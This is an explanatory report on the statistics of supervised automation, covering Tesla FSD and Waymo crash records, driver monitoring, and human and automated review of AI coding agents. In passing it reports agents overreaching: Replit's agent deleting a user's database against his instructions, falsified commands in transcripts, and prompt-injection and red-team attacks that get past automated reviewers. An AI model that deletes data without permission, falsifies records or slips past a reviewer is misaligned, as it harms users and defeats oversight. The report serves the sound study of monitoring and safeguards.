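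According to The Decoder, METR has asked AI companies to log incidents of misbehavior routinely and to let independent researchers investigate the worst ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. This would help most with failures inside the companies. It would also help with public products if the logs included ordinary failures like Lemkin's.

### Are the companies' own logs enough?

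Companies can reply that their internal records are a better place to look for failures than the public record. A provider may hold records of millions of sessions, including failures that the user never noticed, and its engineers can fix a problem without waiting for press coverage. Two cases give this argument some support. Anthropic found serious damage by reviewing sessions that its systems had flagged, and OpenAI paused its long-running model because of what its staff saw inside the company.

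But a log of what an agent did often isn't enough to tell whether the user wanted it done. The same command can delete an unwanted folder or a year of lecture notes. The model's developer may see only the requests sent to the model, while the damage happens in another company's product. Logs can also be wrong. Over 7% of the transcripts that Wijk and colleagues examined contained falsified commands, although all the falsifications they found were small experiments and easy to spot. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI held the transcripts, but the victim stopped the attack before OpenAI had traced it.

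Whether logs catch most problems is a factual question, and companies could publish the figures needed to answer it. The most useful would be the overlap between what users report and what the company's monitoring finds. Suppose that in three months users report 200 cases of serious damage, and monitoring had already flagged 150 of them before the complaints arrived. Monitoring then caught 75% of the failures that users noticed. If it found 1,200 genuine cases in all, and if it catches the same share of every kind of failure, the true total is

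1,200 ÷ 0.75 = 1,600.

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way, by marking some and counting how many of them turn up in the next catch. The method assumes that the two ways of finding failures are independent, and here they probably aren't. A wiped database is easy to detect, both for its owner and for the software that scans the logs, while both may miss a wrong balance. The 75% is therefore probably too high and the 1,600 too low.

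To correct for this, somebody would have to examine a random sample of sessions that nobody had flagged or complained about, and ask some of the users whether they got what they wanted. If one such session in 10,000 involved a serious failure, a sample of 10,000 would contain about one, so the sample would have to be large or concentrate on riskier work, such as changes to live databases. A company would also need to publish its definition of serious damage and the number of sessions, and let an outsider check the count, all of which it could do without releasing customers' files.

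## How much does a record of use without disaster prove?

Suppose a company searches its logs thoroughly and finds no serious failure in 10,000 sessions with its agent. Serious failures may be impossible, or just rare enough that none has happened yet. A short calculation shows how high the failure rate could still be.

### The rule of three

Let *p* be the chance of a serious failure in one session, and assume that it is the same in every session and that sessions don't affect one another. The chance that one session goes well is 1 − *p*, so the chance that *n* sessions all go well is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians reject any value of *p* that would produce such a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they cannot reject satisfies

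(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if *n* sessions pass without a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. After 10,000 clean sessions, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If customers then run a million sessions a day, there could be as many as 300 serious failures a day, though the true number may be far lower.

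Drug regulators require the same calculation when a suspected side effect has not appeared in any trial, according to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises readers of a trial that found no harm to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it. If a company detects only a share *s* of its agents' serious failures, the bound rises to 3/(*sn*). A company that detects one failure in ten and has found none in 10,000 sessions can rule out only rates above 3 in 1,000.

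The sessions also have to be independent. Ten thousand sessions at one firm, all on the same code, are much weaker evidence than 10,000 sessions with different users.

### How far a car would have to drive

In 2016, Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organization RAND, applied this reasoning to fully autonomous cars. There had been 1.09 deaths for every 100 million miles driven in the United States in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, an autonomous fleet would have to drive

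3 ÷ 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

without a single death. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 mph would need about 12.5 years.

That is the minimum, and if one person died, the 3 in the formula would become about 4.7 and the fleet would need roughly 435 million miles. Showing that the cars were better than human drivers would take much longer. If their death rate were 20% lower, a test with an 80% chance of detecting the difference would take about 11 billion miles, or about 500 years for the same hundred cars. Injuries are more common than deaths, so testing for them takes far less driving. About 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would be enough to show that the cars' injury rate was no higher than that of human drivers.

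Kalra and Paddock had small test fleets in mind when they concluded that developers "cannot drive their way to safety" before release. Supervised deployment provides a much larger fleet. Tesla's *Article 39*, a dashboard of evidence supporting the company's application for European approval, shows that North American customers drove about 1.9 billion miles with FSD in 2025, counting only cars with a recent version of Tesla's onboard computer. At that pace, 275 million miles takes less than two months and 11 billion takes about six years. Tesla has enough miles to measure many kinds of crash precisely, but a person was supervising for all of those miles.

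### What the supervisor hides

In supervised use, the rate of harm is approximately

*H* = *E* × *m*,

where *E* is the machine's rate of dangerous errors and *m* is the share of those errors that the person misses. A steady crash record can hide changes in both factors, and those changes matter when the maker removes the supervisor:

| | Machine's errors | Share the person misses | Harm with a supervisor | Harm without one |
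|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older version | One per 10,000 miles | 1% | One per million miles | One per 10,000 miles |
| Newer version | One per 100,000 miles | 10% | One per million miles | One per 100,000 miles |

The newer version's drivers have relaxed, which cancels out the machine's improvement. If the maker removes the driver, harm becomes ten times more frequent with the newer version and a hundred times more frequent with the older one. The maker could not predict either increase from the crash record.

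The rule of three has the same limit. Three million supervised miles without harm show that *H* is probably below one per million miles. If drivers miss 1% of errors, the machine could still be making an error every 10,000 miles, and if they miss fewer, it could be making errors even more often.

The formula omits the fact that many uncaught errors do no harm, and that supervisors sometimes cause harm themselves, like the remote operators who drove Tesla's robotaxis into a fence and a barricade. The machine may also prevent mistakes that the person would have made alone, so the two together could be safer than either. Tesla makes this argument in its European application, saying that judging FSD only on how it carries out maneuvers would overlook the driver's ability to take over and the system that monitors the driver. That is a reasonable defense of a product that will always have a driver,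 but it also means that crash rates with a driver present are poor evidence that the product would be safe without one.

### Do partly automated cars crash less?

Studies of older cars offer little evidence that a driver with a Level 2 system is safer than a driver without one. In 2021, the Highway Loss Data Institute compared insurance claims for BMW and Nissan cars with different equipment. IIHS (2024) reports that Nissan Rogues with collision warning and automatic emergency braking had 8% fewer claims for damage to other people's vehicles. Adding Nissan's Level 2 system, ProPILOT Assist, did not reduce claims further. BMW's Level 2 system did not significantly reduce claims beyond the reduction from the car's other safety features.

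Insurance claims include many scrapes in parking lots, where nobody uses a Level 2 system, so they could easily hide a benefit on highways. Cicchino (2024), in *Convenience or safety system?*, looked for that benefit in police reports from 17 states. The study covered the same cars but only the crashes that a Level 2 system might prevent, mainly rear-end collisions and crashes in which a car drifted out of its lane.

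Nissan Rogues with ProPILOT Assist crashed less often than Rogues without it, but something else about the cars or their owners was probably responsible. On highways, Rogues with the system had 26% fewer rear-end crashes per mile than those with only collision warning and emergency braking, and 25% fewer lane-departure crashes than those with only lane-departure prevention. But the reductions were even larger, at 43% and 31%, on roads with speed limits of 35 mph or less, where drivers would rarely use the system.

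Better headlights may explain part of the difference. Rogues with ProPILOT Assist were more likely to have good headlights, and the difference in highway lane-departure crashes was larger in the dark. But earlier IIHS research found that headlights of that quality cut single-vehicle crashes at night by about 15%, while the Rogues with ProPILOT Assist had 43% fewer lane-departure crashes in the dark. Good headlights would also do little to prevent a driver from hitting a car with its taillights on. Another possible explanation is that people who pay extra for a Level 2 system drive differently.

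For BMWs, Cicchino found no significant difference in lane-departure crashes. The estimate was an 11% reduction, but the true effect could plausibly be anything from a 32% reduction to a 17% increase, so the system may have helped. Nobody knew how often the BMW drivers used their system, but in one study Volvo drivers had theirs on for 8% to 20% of their highway miles, depending on the version. If a system halved crashes while it was on, and drivers used it for 20% of their highway miles, highway crashes would fall by only 10%, too little for this study to detect.

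The low-speed comparison could also mislead, because the mileage data did not separate road types. If owners of cars with ProPILOT Assist drive a larger share of their miles on highways, the study understates the system's benefit there and overstates it on slow roads. The cars also date from 2013 to 2019, and newer systems may do better. The studies therefore do not settle whether Level 2 systems prevent crashes, but they show how easily a maker could credit its software with a benefit that comes from better headlights or from differences in who buys the cars.

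### Seven times safer than what?

Tesla claims a much larger benefit. Its finance chief said in July 2025 that a car on FSD was ten times safer, and the company states on its website that FSD has seven times fewer major collisions than the average driver. In May 2026, Reuters published a review of Tesla's method. Ten of the 11 traffic-safety researchers Reuters consulted said the statistics amounted to misleading marketing.

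The largest problem was how Tesla defined a crash. For its own cars, it counted crashes in which an airbag deployed, but it compared them with a federal figure for crashes in which a vehicle needed towing, which are often milder. Marco Benedetti, a former NHTSA statistician now at the University of Michigan, redid the ten-times calculation for Reuters using airbag crashes on both sides, and the advantage fell to about three times.

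Even the corrected figure compares cars of very different ages. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old and the average American vehicle is 12.8, and newer cars of every make are more likely to have emergency braking and other features that prevent crashes. Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on during the crash or the five seconds before it, whereas NHTSA's reporting rule uses 30 seconds. If FSD steers into danger and the driver takes over six seconds before the crash, Tesla leaves the crash out. Neither window is perfect, so Tesla could publish its results for both.

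Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal repeated these objections in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They added that a severe crash can destroy the equipment that reports it, so the worst crashes may be missing from Tesla's data. *New Tesla FSD safety data*, by Carnegie Mellon University engineer Phil Koopman, had made the same point in November 2025. Koopman knew of several fatal crashes from which Tesla said it had received no data. Manually driven Teslas can lose their data in the same way, so the missing data matters most when Tesla compares its cars with federal figures, which do not depend on a signal from the car.

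Tesla did not respond to detailed questions from Reuters or to requests for comment on the letter, according to Claims Journal's *Senators Ask for Review of Tesla's 'Full Self-Driving' Safety Data* (2026). NHTSA said it was reviewing the letter.

Tesla comes closest to answering these objections with its European dashboard, which at least partly addresses two of them. It compares FSD with Teslas that people drove themselves with emergency braking and similar features available, separately for four kinds of road. Major collisions were 40% to 69% less frequent with FSD, depending on the road, so drivers went about 1.7 to 3.2 times as far between them. Koopman had calculated a similar figure, 1.8, from Tesla's earlier highway data. Tesla's own better comparison therefore shows an advantage much smaller than sevenfold.

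Part of what remains may come from when drivers choose to switch FSD on, since they may prefer to drive themselves in blinding sun, heavy traffic or a construction zone. Tesla acknowledges that it cannot adjust its fleet figures for traffic, weather, time of day or the difficulty of the situation, and it tells readers not to treat the comparisons as estimates of cause and effect. Because the drivers' choices are unmeasured, the comparisons can't show whether FSD prevents many crashes or none.

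Regulators have to decide anyway. The Netherlands and seven other European countries had approved the system by early October 2026, according to The News International's *Tesla FSD Europe approval faces safety doubts* (2026). EU member states may vote on wider approval on December 15, according to ETSC's *Q&A* (2026).

In its application, Tesla said its engineers drove 793,000 miles with FSD in eight European countries without a collision that it attributed to the system. By the rule of three, that is enough to rule out a rate higher than about one such collision every 264,000 miles. But North American customers have had only one major collision every 5.3 million miles with FSD on, according to Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven*. To show that FSD did as well in Europe, the engineers would have needed to drive about 16 million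 miles without a major collision, twenty times as many as they did. As professionals, they may also have supervised FSD more carefully than customers do.

Tesla now also has data from European customers. Alvarez (2026), in *Tesla opens its FSD Supervised evidence dashboard*, reports the company's claim of 4.1 times fewer crashes over 63 million miles of customer driving. That is a more useful sample, though those customers also chose when to switch the system on.

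### Taking the supervisor away

Tesla's robotaxis in Austin look like a test of the company's software without a driver. Fortune (2026) counted 14 crashes in an estimated 800,000 miles by mid-January 2026, or one every 57,000 miles. Tesla's figure for an average driver is one minor collision every 229,000 miles, so the robotaxis seemed to crash four times as often. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* contrasted this with the good record of customers using FSD and concluded that the advantage disappears once the safety net is gone.

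But the safety net was still there. Electrek found that a safety monitor was present in all 17 crashes that Tesla reported through March 2026, and Tesla began removing monitors from some cars only that January. (A monitor in the passenger seat probably has less control than a driver, so supervision may have been weaker than in a customer's car.)

The fourfold figure is also rough. Electrek had extrapolated the mileage from Tesla's earnings data. If ordinary drivers average one crash every 229,000 miles, they would have about 3.5 crashes over that distance. The robotaxis had 14, which is clearly more, but with so few crashes the real ratio could be anywhere from about two to seven. Tesla also reported incidents that an ordinary driver might never mention, such as touching a curb at 2 mph. Dropping the crashes that other people caused would be the wrong way to correct for this, because the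 figure for ordinary drivers includes such crashes too. The Austin record gives no sign that the robotaxis were safer than ordinary drivers, and it doesn't show how they would do unsupervised.

Waymo's record is better evidence of how a machine performs on its own. Nobody sits at the wheel of its robotaxis to catch errors, so *m* is close to 1 and the crash rate is roughly the machine's own. According to Reuters, Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same cities, adjusts for the kinds of roads and neighborhoods they drive in, and counts the same kind of crash for both. It works with outside researchers and publishes in peer-reviewed journals. Koopman cites Waymo's claim that its cars have 79% fewer airbag crashes than human drivers.

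This result has limits too. It applies to the places where Waymo operates, which have been extensively mapped, and the company takes part in the studies of its own cars. For minor crashes, which are easier to overlook than airbag crashes, the comparison depends on estimates of how many crashes human drivers never report. Kalra and Paddock cite a study suggesting that people fail to report 60% of crashes.

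Waymo also had too few miles to show that its death rate was below the American average. It had driven more than 200 million driverless miles by early 2026, according to EVXL. The American rate in 2024 was 1.20 deaths per 100 million miles, so by the rule of three Waymo would need 250 million miles without a death.

Waymo's figures also do not show that a good supervised record predicts a good unsupervised one. To test that, a company would have to publish crash rates for the same software on the same roads, before and after it removed the supervisor.

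### When the past stops being a guide

The rule of three assumes that the chance of failure stays the same, but developers keep changing their products. Former employees told Reuters that each FSD update improved some driving behaviors and made others worse. A clean record is, strictly, evidence only about the version that produced it. Much of that evidence probably carries over when the change is small, but nobody can tell how much from the mileage alone. Tesla's fleet is large enough to build a new record on common crashes within weeks, but a company with a few thousand users may replace its model before learning much about it.

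People also start to use the product differently. As FSD improved, customers used it more off the highway, and the highway share of its miles fell from 68% in 2024 to 63% in 2025. If the system crashed once every 10 million miles on highways and once every 2 million elsewhere, that shift alone would raise its overall crash rate by about 9%, with no change in how the software drove. The work given to an agent can change more abruptly, and a long clean record in software engineering is little evidence of how the same agent will handle a hospital's records.

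A million sessions without disaster may show only that nobody has tried to attack the agent yet. Attackers don't encounter situations at random, so a weakness that ordinary users would trigger once in a billion sessions can cause trouble every day once an attacker learns to trigger it. Many copies of the agent can then fail at once, since they all share the weakness.

For the worst harms, even an impressive record leaves too much risk. A million sessions without a catastrophe rule out rates above about 3 in a million. If the worst outcome is a $10,000 loss, the remaining risk is at most three cents per session, which most users would accept. But if it is $1 billion in damage, the threshold in California's law, the expected loss could still be up to $3,000 per session. Collecting enough clean sessions to make that figure small would take too long, so developers need other grounds for believing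 that the catastrophe won't happen, such as a limit on what the agent can reach.

### What would have happened otherwise

A developer can learn more about the machine from a supervised record by studying each intervention. Kalra and Paddock note that after a trained operator takes over a test car, engineers can work out what the car would have done alone and whether it would have crashed.

Suppose a fleet drives 10 million miles with 1,000 takeovers and two crashes that the system caused. The crash rate is one per 5 million miles. Engineers then replay the takeovers in simulation and find that most were matters of comfort or caution, but that 38 of them prevented a crash. The machine therefore made 40 errors that would have led to a crash without a driver, and the drivers missed two of them. In terms of the earlier formula,

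*E* = 40 ÷ 10 million = one per 250,000 miles, and *m* = 2 ÷ 40 = 5%.

The developer now has both factors and can predict that removing the driver would make crashes about 20 times more frequent. The developer could not have predicted this from a count of miles between takeovers.

The estimate depends on the accuracy of the simulation. Engineers have to guess whether the car would have braked a moment later, and whether a pedestrian would have jumped back. If they are unsure about another 40 takeovers, the machine's error rate could be twice as high. The developer also has an interest in deciding that a takeover was unnecessary, so an outsider should check a sample. Engineers would also have to review a random sample of ordinary driving to find errors that the driver missed but that did no harm.

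If a user rejects a command, engineers can run it on a copy of the user's files to see what it would have deleted. They can't test an email this way, because the damage depends on what the recipient does with it. But users may reject few dangerous commands. If they do no better than the testers in Anthropic's experiment, a developer who studies only rejected commands will miss about six in seven of the dangerous ones, and will have to look for the rest among the commands that users approved.

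## Which arrangements make supervision more effective?

Telling supervisors to stay alert is the easiest way to address poor supervision and probably the least effective. Companies can also change who supervises, what they ask supervisors to do, and how much damage a missed error can cause.

| Arrangement | How it could help | Main cost | Claim it supports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driver monitoring | Brings a distracted driver's eyes back to the road | Unwelcome alerts | Mainly oversight |
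| Trained, paid supervisors | An employer selects, rests and checks them | Wages | Both |
| Fewer, weightier decisions | Save attention for questions the user can answer | Nobody checks the other steps | Oversight |
| Seeded tests | Make danger less rare and measure how often people catch it | Time and false alarms | Both |
| Automated reviewer | Checks risky actions without getting tired | Mistakes it may share with the agent | Mainly oversight |
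| Limits and ways to undo | Make a missed error less harmful | A less capable agent | Oversight, by keeping harm low |
| Evaluators inside companies | Let outsiders check the company's evidence | Confidentiality and staff time | Evidence |

### Cameras and steering wheels

*Effectiveness of Driver Monitoring Systems* (2022), a study by the American motoring association AAA, compared two cars that monitored the driver by camera with two that relied on steering-wheel sensors. On a California toll road, four researchers took their hands off the wheel and looked away until the car alerted them, looked back for about five seconds, and then looked away again. On average, the cameras alerted them about 50 seconds sooner than the steering-wheel sensors did.

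AAA also reports that the share of time testers were engaged was about five times as high in cars with cameras as in cars with wheel sensors. Because the testers followed a script that had them look up at every alert, this result shows that cameras give earlier and more frequent alerts, but not that ordinary drivers respond to them. Cameras were also harder to fool. When testers tried to outwit the systems during ten-minute drives, they managed a little over two minutes of simulated distraction with cameras and more than five with wheel sensors.

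The kind of alert also affects how quickly people take over. In *Human Factors Evaluation of Level 2 and Level 3 Automated Driving Concepts* (Blanco, Atwood and colleagues, 2015), 25 people did tasks on a tablet in a partly automated car on a test track. They took 4.8 seconds on average to take over when the alert was only a light, and 1.3 seconds when the seat also vibrated. At 70 mph, a car travels about 360 feet in the 3.5 seconds saved.

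Locking drivers out of the automation for the rest of a trip mostly affects those who ignore reminders, rather than those who have learned to answer them without watching the road. In the month-long Autopilot study by IIHS and MIT, drivers typically answered the first reminder within about three seconds, and only 72 of the 3,858 warnings escalated. One driver accounted for most of the lockouts, so they evidently did little to deter that driver.

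### What the ratings reward

In *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024), IIHS rated one of 14 systems acceptable, two marginal and 11 poor. To meet the reminder requirements, a car had to give two kinds of alert, such as a sound and a light, within 10 seconds of the driver disengaging, and add a third kind or start slowing down before 20 seconds. If the driver still did not respond, the car had to begin slowing by 35 seconds, call for help and lock the driver out of the system. Only GM's system met all the emergency requirements.

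Ford's systems nearly met the separate requirements for monitoring, but they failed to detect when a tester was holding a phone-sized foam block. The Mustang Mach-E was rated poor overall. The timing requirements also suit a driver who looks away from the road continuously, but the driver in the San Antonio crash kept glancing back.

The European rating program Euro NCAP now tests for that pattern. It raised the points available for driver monitoring from 2 to 25 in 2026, according to Auto Express. Under its *Safe Driving Driver Engagement Protocol* (2026), a car should detect a single look away of three to four seconds, and short glances away that add up to 10 seconds within any 30. The San Antonio driver was looking away for four seconds in every five, so he would have reached the 10-second limit after 12.5 seconds. But the stopped Honda was in clear view for only about 12 seconds, so the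 alert would have come in time only if he had already been glancing away before the Honda came into view.

The test also covers phones in several positions, including high on the steering wheel, but it excludes a phone held in the middle of the driver's view through the windshield. Phone use there is presumably the hardest for a camera to detect, because the driver's eyes point toward the road. In April 2026 the NTSB asked NHTSA to require that new Level 2 cars distinguish between a driver looking at the road and one looking at a phone in the same direction.

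Euro NCAP awards at least half of its points for driver distraction to cars that compensate for it, for example by making collision-avoidance systems react earlier. Such a car may let the driver silence distraction warnings for the rest of the trip after acknowledging the first one. The program therefore partly rewards protecting distracted drivers instead of making them attentive. Protecting them may well save more lives, but it does not improve supervision. Carmakers supply most of the evidence, and laboratories spot-check it.

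Euro NCAP grades driving assistance separately from its star ratings. Under its *Assisted Driving gradings*, a system that gives a lot of help but does little to keep the driver engaged can get the lowest grade. Good designs need not be limited to luxury cars. Business Motoring's *Euro NCAP scores Kia, Toyota high on assisted driving* describes systems in two family SUVs as similarly competent to a Porsche's. But both IIHS and Euro NCAP test what the car does, so a high score doesn't prove that owners pay more attention.

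### Looking at the danger and still hitting it

Reminders can keep supervisors watching without ensuring that they intervene in time. In a Volvo experiment, Victor, Tivesten and colleagues (2018, *Automation Expectation Mismatch*) had people supervise a highly reliable automated car on a test track. Reminders kept the drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved out of the lane and revealed a stationary car or a garbage bag. Although the drivers had received explicit instructions about the system's limits, 21 of 76 (28%) crashed while looking at the object.

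People on a test track may assume that the staff will keep them safe, and some may have thought a garbage bag was safe to hit. But the experiment measured what happened when drivers had to act, which counts of glances or alerts don't show. Victor and colleagues concluded that looking at a threat is not enough and that drivers must also understand that they need to act.

One way to encourage this is to keep the driver involved in steering. Some cars let the driver make small corrections within the lane without switching the automation off. IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* reports a survey in which owners of such cars were 40% to 48% less likely than other owners to say they would keep their hands off the wheel in situations that make most drivers nervous. But more cautious drivers may have chosen these cars, and owners may not do what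 they say they would.

Monitoring might even make some drivers overconfident. *Habits, attitudes, and expectations of regular users of partial driving automation systems* found that users of GM's Super Cruise, which monitors the driver with a camera, were more likely than Tesla or Nissan users to think doing other things while driving was safer with the system on. Super Cruise also allows hands-free driving, which could explain the difference equally well.

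Drivers also have to tolerate the alerts. *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system* notes that people who receive many alerts would probably benefit most from the system, and suggests ways to make it more acceptable to them.

Monitoring can support the evidence claim only if the maker keeps the records and checks them against video. Ford's camera recorded the San Antonio driver as attentive, so its data would have been falsely reassuring if no one had checked it.

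### Paying people to supervise

Companies that test robotaxis employ operators to sit in the car. An employer can select and train them, limit their shifts, review video of them and dismiss those who use a phone, while a carmaker can do little of this with its customers. Uber's crash in Tempe shows that employing someone to watch is not enough if the company neglects these measures.

Short shifts should help, though perhaps less than hoped. If breaks fully restored attention, half-hour shifts would have reduced the misses in Mackworth's two-hour clock test by about a third, but his volunteers would still have missed roughly one signal in six.

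Little public evidence shows how many dangers trained operators catch. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) found in *Rise of the machines* that Waymo's cars were involved in 68% fewer crashes serious enough to report to the police than human drivers in the same areas, but that result covers only driverless cars. About a third of the robotaxi crashes they judged reportable or possibly reportable happened outside driverless operation, but a crash count cannot show how many crashes an operator prevented.

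Wages are the obvious cost of supervision. If an operator costs $30 an hour and the car averages 25 mph, supervision costs $1.20 a mile. At that rate, supervising the 275 million miles that Kalra and Paddock calculated for a test of fatality rates would cost $330 million. The wage is an assumption, but the example shows why a company might prefer to have paying customers supervise instead.

Professional supervision can support both claims during a test program, because operators can be alert and record why they took over. But their record is much weaker evidence of how well customers would supervise. If trained operators miss 1% of a car's errors, the developer still has to find out what share ordinary owners miss.

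### Fewer questions that matter more

Claude Code's users push back on plans far more often than on single commands, and some companies now try to save people's attention for the actions that matter most. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) reports that Kai Zhou, an engineer at Nuro, built a tool that approved the routine 90% of an agent's actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Zhou now uses Anthropic's automated reviewer but still checks each of the agent's comments on colleagues' code before it goes out. At the payroll company Gusto, Chad Kunsman checks every step by hand when an agent is working on live systems.

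A person who sees a tenth of the requests can spend ten times as long on each, but might not. In Yan's experiment, people who saw fewer prompts approved slightly more of the actions that went beyond the user's request. The Nuro and Gusto examples are customer stories on Anthropic's website, so they show that the method is practical, but not that it prevents harm.

Sorting the requests adds another place where errors can get through. If the sorter passes on a share *q* of the dangerous requests, and the person catches a share *d* of those, the share caught overall is

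*q* × *d*.

If a sorter passed 80% of dangerous requests to a person who caught half of those, together they would stop 40%. Anthropic's paid testers, who saw every prompt, caught only 13.6%. If the person were no more careful than those testers, the total would fall to about 11%.

Approving an agent's plan protects the user only if software stops the agent from departing from it. Lemkin had told Replit's agent to show him every change before making it, but the agent deleted his database anyway.

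### Planted dangers in routine work

Airports use seeded tests during ordinary baggage screening. Software inserts a picture of a gun, knife or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. After the screener responds, the software reveals that the threat was artificial. This gives screeners practice and their employer a record of which threats each screener catches.

The best reason to expect an improvement comes from a laboratory study of volunteers. *Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe and colleagues, 2007) reports several attempts to stop people missing rare items, most of which failed. Short bursts of practice worked if targets were common during the practice and people were told immediately whether they were right. The benefit continued after targets became rare again and the feedback stopped. This is indirect evidence for airports, because volunteers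 search for only an hour or so, while screeners do it for years.

Wolfe and colleagues attributed the misses mainly to people becoming more willing to call a bag clear, not to a loss of ability to see what was in it. Practice makes people more willing to raise the alarm, so they will probably also stop more harmless bags. Similarly, a software company that planted dangerous commands should expect reviewers to reject more harmless ones.

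Suppose one approval prompt in 1,000 is dangerous and the company adds one harmless imitation in every 200. Users then see six prompts per 1,000 that look dangerous instead of one, and when they approve an imitation, the company can immediately explain what they missed. The company has to block the imitation's command from running and tell users that it runs these tests. If the imitations look different from real dangers, users will learn to spot the imitations instead.

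The same tests measure supervision directly. With one test for each of 10,000 users, a company could estimate the average catch rate to within about one percentage point. It would learn much less about any individual, since someone who catches five of ten planted commands could have a true catch rate from about 19% to 81%. The average applies only while the tests continue, because people may relax again once the tests stop.

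Carmakers cannot place a stopped car on a public highway to test whether drivers notice it. They can run such tests on a track, as Volvo did, but drivers there know they are in a study.

### A second model as the reviewer

An automated reviewer must judge what a command would do and whether the user authorized it. Claude Code skips this review for reading files and for editing files within the project. Anthropic described a two-stage reviewer for riskier actions, such as shell commands. The first stage is a quick filter that answers only yes or no and leans toward blocking. If it flags the action, the model reasons through the case before deciding.

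Adding the second stage reduced false alarms but let more dangerous actions through. In early tests, the quick filter alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of the dangerous actions in a set of 52 from real sessions in which an agent had overreached. With both stages, the reviewer blocked 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of the dangerous ones. Because the set was so small, the true miss rate with both stages could be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but accepted weak evidence of consent. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR", meaning a proposed code change, has not necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history.

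In Anthropic's comparison of flagged sessions, serious unrequested harm was more common with manual approval (6.3%) than with the reviewer (2.4%). Users chose their own arrangement rather than being randomly assigned, so the groups may differ in skill, caution or type of work. The comparison also covered only users who had agreed to share their data.

The selection of sessions could produce the whole difference. Suppose there are 10,000 sessions of each kind, and ten in each group involve serious harm, all of them flagged. The safety systems flag 160 manual sessions in total but 420 with the reviewer, perhaps because those run longer and contain more unusual actions. The harm rates among flagged sessions are then

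10 ÷ 160 = 6.3% and 10 ÷ 420 = 2.4%,

exactly the percentages Anthropic reported, even though the two arrangements are equally safe. The 160 and 420 are invented, but Anthropic did not publish the real numbers that would rule this out.

Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, tested the reviewer by inserting artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. It shared some successful attacks with Anthropic and withheld others. Anthropic then gave the reviewer more information about the projects it was protecting. The improved reviewer caught about half of the withheld attacks it had previously missed, but missed about 2% of those it had previously caught. Its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%, but that includes attacks Anthropic had seen, so the results on the withheld attacks are better evidence. These figures are not estimates for ordinary work, because Apollo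 designed its attacks to find weaknesses.

Anthropic also paid Trajectory Labs to test prompt injections, in 72 scenarios with ten attempts each. None succeeded against three Claude models with the reviewer on. But even without it, the average success rate was only 0.09%, so the models themselves provided nearly all the protection. OpenAI's figures reveal more about what a reviewer can add. Attacks on its coding agent succeeded 19.03% of the time without a reviewer and 5.83% with one. (OpenAI has since updated its reviewer.)

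Cursor's reviewer can open files to see what a script contains before allowing it to run. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews and that about 7% of chats involve at least one interruption. Those figures show that it seldom gets in the way, but Gomes and McPeak don't report how many dangerous actions it catches.

Blocks are easy to mistake for successes. Vorwerck reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions included a block, and presents this as evidence that the reviewer is doing real work. But if the reviewer wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, and a session contains 26 of them, the chance of at least one false alarm is

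1 − 0.996²⁶ ≈ 10%.

Gusto could therefore see the same figure even if its agents never tried anything dangerous.

Outsiders have also reported cases in which automated reviewers failed to stop harmful actions. Anthropic uses one Claude model to check another, so the reviewer may miss the same errors that the agent does. Suppose a reviewer misses 11% of an agent's errors in tests, and the agent then makes 1,000 dangerous errors in real use. If 100 of them come from a misunderstanding that both models share, the reviewer misses all 100 of those and 99 of the other 900, or about 20%. Anthropic hides the agent's explanations from the reviewer so that the agent cannot talk it into a bad decision, but this doesn't help with mistakes that both models would make independently. A reviewer built on another company's model might share fewer of the agent's mistakes, though models trained on similar data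 can still make the same ones.

A good reviewer keeps harm low by doing most of the checking the user would otherwise do, so it serves the aim of limiting harm more than it supports the claim that a person catches the failures. It also records every action it blocks, but it doesn't flag the dangerous actions it allows, so someone has to look for those in a random sample.

### Making mistakes cheaper

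A company can also reduce the damage from errors that nobody catches. If *E* is the rate of dangerous errors, *m* the share missed and *L* the average loss from each, the expected loss is

*E* × *m* × *L*.

Halving *m* halves the loss. A daily backup can reduce the average loss from a month of work to a day, or by about 97%, however inattentive the user is. Dropbox's saved copies made it possible to recover Baude's lecture notes.

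Limits can also prevent some actions without relying on anyone to notice a problem at the right moment. Anthropic designed its reviewer never to approve sending a user's code or secrets to an outside destination, so a user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. According to Vorwerck, Nuro's engineers block commands that delete whole folders, and an engineering manager at Garner Health does not let the reviewer approve messages to other people.

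Restricting an agent reduces what it can do, which is the usual objection. A sandbox, which isolates the agent from the rest of the computer and usually from the internet, is safe but takes work to maintain, and Anthropic notes that any task needing network access breaks the isolation. Willison still thinks the answer to prompt injection is to find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm. A backup cannot undo a sent email or a leaked password, so limiting what the agent can do is more useful in those cases.

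Cars have fewer ways to undo a mistake, but carmakers can still restrict where and how the automation works. The NTSB asked the Department of Transportation for guidelines on maximum speeds for these systems. It also asked Ford to let BlueCruise run in new cars only when automatic emergency braking is turned on. In the IIHS's 2024 ratings, only three of the 14 systems met all the requirements for keeping seat belts and crash-prevention features in use.

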